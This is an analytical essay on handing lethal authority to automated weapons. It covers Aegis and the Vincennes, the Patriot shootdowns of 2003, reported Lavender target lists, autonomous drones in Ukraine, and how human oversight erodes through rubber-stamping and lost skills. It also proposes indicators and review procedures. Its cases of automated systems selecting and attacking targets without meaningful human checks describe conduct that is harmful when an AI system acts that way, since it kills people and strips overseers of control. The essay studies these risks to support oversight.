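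The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had the right altitude data, which showed the airliner climbing. The crew reported it as descending, as an attacking fighter might. One likely reason is that the display gave altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to mentally compare readings from different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued without success for a rate-of-change display in the 1970s.

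Another explanation is that the computer automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have heard about an aircraft that really was descending.

The Navy had tested Aegis at sea, but under easy conditions. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, reported that crews in those tests could roughly predict when a threat would appear, where it would come from and what type it would be. Its staff had done their interviews before the shootdown, so the findings were less likely to be shaped by hindsight.

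CNAS attributes the shootdown to mental overload and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. This is plausible, since Aegis had the correct altitude and the crew didn't. But a correct altitude doesn't show that Aegis would not have fired in automatic mode. That would depend on how its rules used altitude and what other factors they included. The case is better evidence that a person can keep the final decision and still base it on wrong information.

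### Patriot's reputation before 2003

The Patriot missile system is the best-documented case of an armed force giving a weapon more authority and then taking that authority back. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the case in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires operator approval, while its automatic mode leaves operators only a veto. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army could tolerate a high risk of mistaken launches in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart.

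Hawley's early studies supported the view that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode.

The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude toward automatic operation. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched to the automatic mode. The Army was proud of the result. Hawley says that pride turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

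Patriot's reputation was better than the evidence justified. Critics disputed how many Scuds it had stopped, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It also failed to intercept the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. As Ding explains, the software's tracking became less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

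In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army then shortened training and used less experienced crews. Training concentrated on set drills, and instructors taught operators to trust the software. Later tests showed that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. According to Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

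### The 2003 shootdowns

The US Army deployed Patriot to Iraq in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. These rules tightly limited the types of target they could engage, but the limit depended on the software classifying each object correctly.

On 23 March the Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both airmen. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

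After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made them ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley believes that it flew toward the nonexistent missile, switched on its own seeker and found the aircraft.

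The standby arrangement resembled operator approval because a person had to make a launcher ready before it could fire. But that person wasn't deciding whether to attack a target, and may not have known that readying the launcher would trigger a launch. The air base could create the same risk by switching its classifier to veto mode and relying on powered-down interceptors for safety. Someone who powered them up for maintenance could then start an attack.

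### One success rate and two error rates

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and called its missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether one counts errors per engagement or per coalition sortie. Its crews carried out eleven engagements, nine against real missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. Ding gives 25% of twelve, which evidently counts the F-16's attack on the battery. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties.

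If Patriot wrongly attacked one in every 20,500 friendly flights, then in a war with 41,000 flights and nine enemy missiles, about two of its eleven engagements would be wrong. The same software in a war with 400 flights and nine missiles would make 0.02 wrong engagements on average, so its record would almost certainly be clean. The calculation is rough, since many of the 41,000 flights may never have come within range of a battery, but it shows why a clean record means little without a count of the harmless objects that passed by. The fixed zone at the air base keeps that number down by excluding the base's own aircraft. The Board recommended a similar measure for Patriot, safe corridors for returning aircraft.

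### Who or what was at fault

The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The system for identifying friendly aircraft, which sends a coded signal and waits for the right reply, had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries had poor links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. Their mostly automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The Board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

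Hawley doubts that armed forces can rely so heavily on supervision. An Army general had asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very bad at this, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Patriot's crews had a veto, but their training had given them little reason or ability to use it. He also criticises the automatic mode for having few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without taking it over.

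Ding puts more of the blame on the way the Army bought the software. The manufacturer, Raytheon, fixed the requirements first and postponed most user testing until the design was nearly finished, when changes were expensive. He argues that more experienced crews would still have had too little time and information to overrule the software.

This seems right for the Tornado, because a crew with one minute, a wrong classification and an unreliable identification system had little reliable information. It is less convincing for the F/A-18, because a tactical director who remembered which mode the batteries were in would have known what readying the launchers would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding that officer, but Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

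After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a battery could get permission, so this more or less removed Patriot from the war. The decision did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop. If Iraq had fired a few more, the decision might have led to more deaths than the shootdowns did.

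The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews how to question a classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer and that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

His account has a bias that he partly acknowledges. He had warned of these failures in 1992, which could make them look more predictable than they were. He says specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors far better than their number or timing. He also doesn't oppose automatic modes, since operators who intervene too much during a mass missile attack could let missiles through. The case supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the Army took a mode it had needed against one kind of threat, relied on it among thousands of friendly aircraft, and left known faults uncorrected while making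 the people who were supposed to catch them less capable. The case doesn't show that operator approval would have stopped the nine missiles.

### Lavender and the approval of target lists

The Israeli military's reported use of Lavender concerns a different kind of authority, over who goes on a list of people to attack. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described the system in the Israeli publication +972 Magazine. According to *Israel’s lethal AI* (Nover), the reports relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officials, who said the software was trained to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. It reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people.

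According to Fortune (2024), the military used to reserve such assassinations for senior operatives whom it had assessed thoroughly, but changed this after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Staff then reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's choices and found about 90% of them correct, after which the army reportedly gave officers much wider permission to use the system. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reports that officers could adopt the lists without having to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man.

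At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. At 20 minutes per name, the same work would take more than 12,000 hours, or about six working years. A commander who wants thousands of targets in a few weeks therefore has a strong incentive to accept the quicker check. If the reports are right, a person formally approved every attack but relied almost entirely on the software's decisions to do so.

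The Israeli military (IDF) denies the central claim. It says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also says that analysts must verify each target independently and that expected civilian harm must be assessed for each strike.

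Parts of the two accounts can both be true. A rule may require an independent check that tired officers complete in 20 seconds. The IDF also says that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target did not change during the war, but a force can attack many more people under the same legal rule if it drops a stricter practice of its own. But the accounts conflict directly over whether the software predicted who was a militant. In an earlier statement, quoted by the AI Incident Database, the IDF acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". This confirms that the military automated some of the work, but not that it used Lavender as Abraham describes.

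*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. But it says the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### What a 90% sample can establish

Even if the sample check happened as reported, the 90% figure is not enough to answer most of the important questions. A random sample can give a good estimate for the list it came from. If the staff drew 300 names and found 270 correct, for example, the true share for the whole list would probably be between 86% and 93%. On a list of 37,000, between 2,600 and 5,100 people would then probably be wrongly marked, with 3,700 as the best estimate.

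The estimate applies only to names chosen in the same way. If software ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, a longer list includes people ranked as less likely. If the first 10,000 names were 95% correct and the next 27,000 were 80% correct, the complete list would be 84% correct, but a check made when it had only 10,000 names would have shown 95%. A sample can also become outdated, for instance when people on the list change the phones or addresses by which the software recognises them.

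"Accuracy" can also mean different things. In the calculation above, it is the share of marked people who really are militants. It could instead mean the share of all people whom the software classifies correctly, which can hide many more errors. Suppose a population of a million adults includes 30,000 militants, and the software classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would mark 29,700 militants and 9,700 civilians, so about one in four people on its list would be there by mistake.

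Someone must also decide which of the software's answers are correct. If the checkers used the same intelligence files as the software, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. Checking whether people had some connection to an armed group is also less informative than checking whether they were fighters.

A brief check by an officer may remove very few errors. Suppose that ten of every 100 names on a target list are wrong, and that two of those ten are women. An officer who only confirms that each target is a man would remove the two women and leave eight wrong names among 98, or 8.2%.

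A sample of names contains no information about who else is in the building. An attack on a correctly identified militant can kill his family and neighbours, and whether it is lawful depends partly on the expected harm to them.

People misidentify targets too. CNAS cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and human operators made most of those mistakes. A fair comparison would need the error rate of analysts who examined the same people without the software. If theirs was also 10%, the software did not make individual decisions less accurate. But at that rate, a force that attacks 37,000 people instead of 100 makes 3,700 such mistakes instead of ten, so producing targets faster can cause far more harm at the same accuracy.

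### Jamming and the last part of the flight

In Ukraine, jamming has given both sides a reason to let drones make more decisions. A small attack drone normally sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot may lose contact with the drone just as it nears its target.

In terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software then tracks the target through the camera and steers the weapon toward it over the final stretch. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do this after losing contact, according to Just Security, but pilots mostly flew them until the final dive. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target.

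The range of the jamming determines whether it is enough for software to follow a target the pilot has chosen. A drone flying at 30 metres a second through 600 metres of jamming has to follow its target for 20 seconds. If the jamming extends nine kilometres, the drone flies without contact for five minutes, and the pilot may never see the target before losing the connection. The force can then send the drone to a fixed point, accept that it will often fail, or let the software search for a target and choose what to attack.

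In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia, with human operators selecting the targets on their screens. The drones could correct their course after losing the signal and use onboard software to recognise and rank targets. The operation is evidence that such software can help people carry out a difficult attack, but we can't tell how much the software decided without knowing how many drones lost contact.

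Several other reports claim that drones went further.

| Reported event | Source of the claim | How well confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia deploys the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and attack targets by itself (February 2025) | Ukrainian intelligence | An opponent's assessment of what the drone can do, which doesn't show how often it attacks without an operator |
| Ten Ukrainian "Terminator" drones find and attack Russian soldiers without a person in the loop (reported 10 June 2026) | Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer | A developer's claim, with no independent confirmation cited |
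| A Russian drone kills three civilians in Zaporizhzhia (July 2026) | Ukrainian air defence commanders | Physical evidence from the drone supports autonomous flight but doesn't settle how it got its target |

Ukrainian intelligence has good reasons to study the V2U drone, but also some reason to stress how dangerous it is. Just Security writes that the drone can reportedly complete an attack alone, but gives no case in which it did so.

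Homeland Security News Wire relays Kokhanovskyy's claim that the ten drones lost their communications link and then relied on onboard AI, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. He develops drones and has an interest in showing that they work. His account omits what a commander would most want to know, such as how large an area the drones searched, whether civilians or Ukrainian troops were nearby, and how many drones attacked nothing or the wrong thing. Even ten correct attacks would be too few to show a low error rate.

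The Zaporizhzhia drone had cameras, an Nvidia chip and apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, so Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had guided itself fully autonomously. If it really had no antenna, nobody could have steered or stopped it by radio. But a person might have programmed a location before launch and left the software to navigate there using the cameras. The three deaths don't show whether a person or the software chose where the drone struck, because they could have resulted from a mistake by either or from a deliberate attack on civilians.

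A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones being used in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts called this a fully autonomous attack, which the manufacturer, STM, still disputes. STM says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Homeland Security News Wire says that AI-assisted systems helped achieve this pace, and Just Security says that AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires.

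Neither account shows what the software was allowed to decide. The rate of attack doesn't show how quickly decisions were made, because planners can spend months preparing a target list before a war starts. If 200 analysts had prepared a list of 1,000 targets in advance, each would have had five targets and could have spent days on each one. People would have had very little time to check the targets if software had produced the list on the morning of the strikes.

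Judging whether people meaningfully approved the targets would require knowing when each target joined the list, who examined it and with what information, how many proposals people rejected, and what investigators later found at the sites. The number of strikes provides none of this information. It shows that the United States attacked quickly with some help from AI, but not whether delegating authority succeeded or failed.

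### Which outcomes become public

Failures usually attract more investigation than uneventful use. The Navy's report on the Vincennes came to 153 pages, but no one writes a report of that length when an Aegis crew watches airliners pass without incident. Suppose 50 forces give a system more authority and five of them suffer a disaster. If investigators publish reports on all five failures but only two of the 45 successes, a reader will find five failures in seven cases, or 71%, when the true rate is 10%.

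Ding's study has a similar imbalance. Three of his four cases are accidents, because he was testing an explanation of accidents. The fourth is the Kabul evacuation of 2021, in which the US Air Force used planning software to schedule more than 2,600 flights. When the software began to fail under the load, its developers repaired it within 12 hours with help from its users. This was a success for planning software, but a mistake would have left an aircraft without fuel support or a place to land, which is quite different from attacking the wrong target.

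The public record probably overstates how often automation harms a force's own side and understates how often it harms others. The Patriot shootdowns killed British and American airmen, whose own governments had the wreckage, the radar records and a strong reason to investigate. Strikes that kill people in enemy territory may get far less scrutiny. Developers also have reason to publicise attacks that worked and keep quiet about those that didn't, so the record can understate failures as well as exaggerate them.

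Decisions to withhold authority produce even less evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to find hidden missile launchers and attack any that matched its target library. It could fly as far as 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or a larger area if the targets were closer. CNAS reports that it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended attacks, especially in larger or longer searches. Nobody knows how many launchers it would have destroyed or how many people it would have killed by mistake.

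## How machine authority can grow without a decision to extend it

When Pentagon leaders declined to field LOCAAS, they deliberately decided not to give the weapon the authority it would have had. Authority can also grow without such a decision, because the work changes while the orders stay the same, or because officials approve many small changes without reviewing their combined effect. In five years, the operator at the air base could still be formally approving every launch but no longer really deciding whether it should happen.

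### More proposals than staff can examine

Suppose three officers at a headquarters check targets that an AI system proposes, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Together they can check 18 an hour. Then a new sensor feed raises the system's output to 90 an hour. The officers could leave the other 72 waiting, but their commander wants them all, so they cut each check to two minutes. They still sign every approval, but they first drop the slowest part of the check, which is looking at the raw intelligence. Nobody hears of a mistake, two minutes becomes the normal time, and the headquarters plans next year's staffing around it.

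Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem with a system that continually reassigns tasks to military units. How much each officer has to monitor depends on the system's output, not the number of staff, and officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense. They conclude that once staff approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. That conclusion goes a little too far, because staff *should* approve almost everything from a system that is almost always right.

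A rising approval rate can also mean that the system has improved, so time per decision and the reasons given for rejections are better evidence of whether officers are still checking its recommendations. A specific reason, such as "this vehicle is an ambulance", shows that the officer looked at the picture.

### Accepted damage on the space shuttle

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 because of damage to O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. It lost Columbia in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing. NASA's engineers had known about both problems for years. In *System Effects*, Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who worked on the Columbia investigation, explains how the engineers came to accept these problems.

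The O-ring problem began on the second shuttle flight, when engineers found erosion they hadn't expected. They studied it, tried to fix it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. One fix was a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle's safe return set a precedent, so engineers could then compare new damage with damage they had already accepted, instead of with the performance they originally expected.

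The pattern of damage made this easier. Flights with little or no damage followed bad ones, so the fixes seemed to work. Unusually severe damage seemed to come from one-off circumstances, and frequent damage began to look normal.

Nobody hid any of this. NASA's four-level launch review was adversarial and open to everyone, but the reviewers relied on the project engineers for information, so they confirmed the earlier judgements. NASA made a formal decision before every launch but never made one about the total change since the first flight.

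In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official Challenger report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the criteria for certifying flights often gradually became less strict. Officials often accepted a risk as safe because earlier flights had survived it. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was still 79%, so the record gave managers little reason to dismiss the engineers' estimate.

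### Ten extensions of 20%

Suppose the air base makes two wrong engagements a year. The commander moves the edge of the closed zone outward, which raises the risk by 20%, and she considers this acceptable. Later she lengthens the hours of operation, then adds a class of target, and each change raises the current risk by another 20%. After n extensions the risk is 1.2ⁿ times the original. It has doubled by the fourth extension and nearly tripled by the sixth. After ten it is about 6.2 times the original, or roughly twelve wrong engagements a year, although nobody approved any single increase of more than 20%.

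If each extension added 20% of the *original* risk, ten of them would only triple it. The risk grows more than that because each 20% applies to a total that earlier extensions have already raised. To keep the total below double the original, each of the ten extensions could add no more than about 7% to the risk at that point.

The early steps would be hard to notice from the base's log. The first extension raises the rate of wrong engagements from one every six months to one every five, and the count varies by more than that through chance alone. By the end, there is about one a month. That would alarm anyone who compared it with the first year, but compared with the rate after the ninth extension, it is only a rise from about ten a year to twelve.

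The calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If an update cut errors by a sixth after every extension, the risk would stay at its original level. The figure of 6.2 illustrates how much risk can grow under a rule of "only slightly worse than last time", and is not an estimate for any real weapon.

### What air-defence crews came to accept

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that the standard of human control over air-defence systems has slipped. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and looked closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As manufacturers upgraded these weapons over decades, operators went from controlling them to supervising them, often with only seconds to question a target. No government announced a lower standard, but armed forces kept using the weapons,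 and Bode and Watts say that this practice itself set a new standard for how much human control is appropriate.

One example is a 1987 US law that allows missile defences to fire only after an "affirmative human decision". Nobody has defined that phrase. Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot, says that in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station. The person could therefore do less without any change to the law's wording. But if nobody ever wrote down what the person had to do, it is also hard to prove that the standard has fallen.

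Governments' public statements have moved the other way. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that an explicit commitment to human control has become a "soft legal norm", an expectation that states share without a binding treaty. If she is right about both trends, governments have promised more human control while their crews exercised less.

The evidence that operators' work has changed is stronger than the evidence that governments lowered a standard. Bode and Watts call their catalogue indicative and acknowledge that much public information on these weapons is vague, forces' rules of engagement are opaque, and a weapon may have an automatic mode its crews never use. Three of the four systems they studied closely had brought down airliners and the fourth had shot down friendly jets, so systems with uneventful histories get less attention. Faster missiles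 are also a good reason for automation.

### Emergency permissions

Suppose a wave of attacks leads headquarters to give the air base the veto mode for thirty days, and then the attacks stop. Whoever ends the permission will be blamed if a drone gets through the following week, while renewing it carries no such risk. By the third renewal, the base has rewritten its drills and moved two operators to other work, so going back has become hard. A list of temporary permissions with their original end dates would reveal this, especially if nobody gave new evidence for the renewals.

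Patriot's automatic mode is the closest documented case to an emergency permission outlasting its emergency. Bode and Watts argue that the mode's publicised success in 1991 helped lead to its use in 2003. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the success rate below 9%. The Army expected ballistic missiles again in 2003 and may have made a new decision to use the mode, so it isn't clear that the earlier permission simply carried over.

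### Limits that exist only in doctrine

Other drones, like the Altius, can apparently do more than they are permitted to do. Loitering munitions, which circle an area before they attack, are usually operated with human approval but appear able to use force without it, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*.

A force might build up a good test record for a weapon using only the mode in which a person approves each attack. Then jamming cuts the radio link, and a commander orders crews to use the mode that doesn't require approval. The software hasn't changed, so a rule that requires new tests after an update doesn't apply, even though all the earlier results came from tests in which a person checked the weapon's choices. Anyone with access to the test report and the current orders could find the problem by comparing the modes they specify.

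Outsiders usually can't make that comparison, because forces often change their rules of engagement and publish little about them. As a result, it isn't known how often commanders have lifted such limits. US policy offers some protection because it treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous from the start, but the air base's veto mode would probably be exempt from senior review.

### Losing the skill to take over

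The air base's classifier gets 80 objects in 100 right in fog. Suppose the operator, working alone from radar and cameras, gets 88. The base lets the machine handle routine nights and cuts her manual practice, and two years later she gets 78. The machine hasn't improved, but a fair comparison now favours it. The commander therefore has a new argument for delegating more, which would leave the operator with even less practice.

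Research on operators supports parts of this. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at recovering when it failed. People who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out what it is doing before they can step in. The time available often predicts their success better than their experience does, so retraining may not be enough if the machine has also become faster.

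The US Army's cuts to Patriot training are an example of how a force can lose the skill to work without a machine. According to an account that Bode and Watts quote, the person who made the decision in the Tornado shootdown was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. A force can detect this loss of skill through regular exercises with the machine off, if it compares the scores with those from before it adopted the machine.

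### Rivals and the cost of delay

Reports that an opponent is fielding autonomous weapons make waiting look riskier. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech that month in which Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". A new team can waive requirements not set by statute, and the Pentagon's AI office will report at least monthly on how fast projects deploy AI.

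Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. The objection is reasonable even if speed matters a great deal, because the monthly figures show when a testing office delays a system by six months but not the accidents it prevented.

These policies are mainly about how fast the Pentagon adopts AI, and adopting a weapon quickly doesn't require giving it more authority. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) describes a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Experts predicted that faster data processing and communication between machines would "inevitably" leave people in supervisory roles. A force could still buy thousands of drones and require human approval for each attack,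 but it would need more operators or have to attack more slowly.

If officers ask to give an AI system more authority by citing what a rival has done, and include no test results, competition is probably driving the extension. The rival's officers may be justifying their own requests in the same way.

### How far the slippery-slope argument holds

Critics of a first extension can cite these processes to argue that it will lead, step by step, to unsupervised operation. The argument holds only if every step happens. If there were five steps and each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be only about 33%.

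Some of the links have good support. Experiments show that people monitor a steadily reliable machine less closely. In both shuttle accidents, experts treated damage they had already accepted as a precedent, and in the Patriot case, the army cut its crews' training because it trusted the automation. The claim that repeated practice lowers the standard governments accept has some support from air defence, with the limits already described.

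The least supported part of the argument is the claim that one extension causes the next. Air defences became more automatic over the same decades that missiles became faster, so each upgrade may have been a separate response to a new threat. If so, refusing an early upgrade would not have prevented later ones.

Gradual expansion can also be stopped. The US Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire in the middle of a war, and the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. NASA always stopped flying to repair clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Similarly, the air base's programme would probably end at once if it shot down the police helicopter, but it might continue if the number of hobby drones it destroyed grew slowly.

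Most of the evidence also comes from disasters. Vaughan warns that hindsight draws attention to what preceded an accident and away from mistakes the organisation avoided. She adds that researchers know less about gradual slides that organisations reversed. The evidence justifies watching for gradual expansion, but not refusing every first step.

### Small steps as good engineering

Careful engineers also work in small steps. The X-62A's crews built up to a dogfight gradually, and Richard and colleagues recommend fielding agentic systems in stages.

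Refusing to extend authority can also lead to deaths. In the earlier illustrative figures, letting the machine act alone prevented 30 missed threats for every 14 wrong engagements it added. Armed forces may also abandon a refusal during the first mass attack. A base that has required operator approval for ten years could switch to unsupervised operation in one night, with crews who have never practised it and no data on how the machine behaves in that mode. Patriot crews made a similar jump in 1991. Extending authority in smaller steps during peacetime can expose faults while someone still has time to stop a launch.

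A careful programme differs from unplanned expansion partly because it has a fixed baseline. The air base could record the two wrong engagements a year that it accepted at the start and set a limit of four. The fourth 20% extension would then break the limit, and the commander would have to argue openly for a higher one. Human control also needs a baseline. Bode and Watts suggest that operators should understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise each choice.

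A baseline also needs someone independent to defend it. NASA redid its analysis of how the shuttle's parts could fail after the Challenger accident, but investigators found after the Columbia accident that its safety offices still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

Each step also needs new evidence from the conditions it adds, not just the absence of an accident since the last step. Gathering that evidence is slow, even for small steps. It takes about 2,500 error-free engagements, or fifteen months at the air base, to show that the error rate is no higher than 0.12%, which is 20% above a starting rate of 0.1%. Staged tests can supply some of the evidence sooner. But if the base extends the system's authority four times in a year, the system's record of use can't have justified each extension.

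Finally, the force must be able to restore operator approval, which an order alone can't do if the base has reassigned the operators or they can no longer do the work. Running the system with operator approval for one week every quarter, including a simulated raid, would show whether the base can still manage it.

### Indicators to track

The override rate is the share of proposals the operator rejects under operator approval, or the share of launches she cancels under operator veto. The table gives invented figures for three years of operator approval at the air base, during which nobody changes the system's formal authority.

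| Indicator | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 98.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Override rate | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Typical seconds per decision | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Planted errors caught | 96% | 92% | 86% | 78% |
| Correct in fog with the machine off | 88% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

The changes each year look small, but over three years the override rate has fallen by three quarters and the time per decision by half. Both could have harmless causes, such as a better classifier and a clearer display. But if the planted errors are as hard to spot as before, these improvements don't explain why the operator now misses 22% of them instead of 4%. Together with the lower scores in fog, this is good evidence that supervision has weakened.

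Averages can hide the worst periods. If the operator takes 20 seconds on quiet nights and three during raids, an average of 12 doesn't show how quickly the most important decisions are made, so the base should record its busiest hours separately.

The indicators also become less useful if commanders turn them into targets. Operators who must reject 2% of proposals can do so by rejecting good ones, and those who must spend at least ten seconds on each proposal can simply wait ten seconds before approving it. Tests that use planted errors are harder to game, as long as operators can't tell which proposals are fake.

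## Procedures for granting, limiting and withdrawing authority

The air base could track all these indicators for years without changing the system's authority, because nobody has a duty to act on them. A procedure can create that duty by naming who may extend the authority, what evidence they need and what would cause it to be withdrawn. US rules cover the first decision to field an autonomous weapon in detail, but contain little about withdrawing authority later.

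### Senior review before development and before fielding

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires non-exempt autonomous weapons to be approved before formal development and again before fielding, when they are made available for real operations. Three senior officials must agree at each stage. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

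The first review mostly covers design and plans. The officials check that commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force, and that the weapon will keep to the time and area the commanders intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request more input from an operator. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Testers need a plan for realistic trials, and lawyers must have finished a preliminary review.

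By the second review, the officials require testers to have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and to have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Crews need training, a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures.

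A review like this might have caught some of Patriot's problems in 2003, such as crews who had learned to trust the software and a launcher command whose effect depended on the mode. But the directive sets no maximum error rate for weapons. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. Human Rights Watch objects that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than the 2012 version's aim to "ensure" robust systems, and that neither version makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides.

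The reviewers could write down a maximum acceptable error rate for each weapon they approve. A single rate for all weapons would make little sense, because a ship's gun firing at a missile and a drone over a city carry very different risks. Without a written rate, one group of officials could approve an air-base system that makes one error in 1,000 proposals and their successors could reject it, and nobody could show that either group had applied the rule wrongly.

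### Which changes at the air base would need review

Most of the exemptions cover weapons that defend something under an operator's supervision. The table applies them to the counter-drone system.

| Proposed use | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approval, with no other mode planned | Not required | The system is semi-autonomous |
| Operator veto against a drone swarm | Not required | Supervised defence of a staffed base against a sudden or massed attack is exempt |
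| Operator veto against people on the ground | Required | That exemption covers only equipment as a target |
| Unsupervised interceptors over the fuel depot | Required | That exemption needs an operator who can intervene |
| Unsupervised jamming of drones | Probably not required | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment is exempt |

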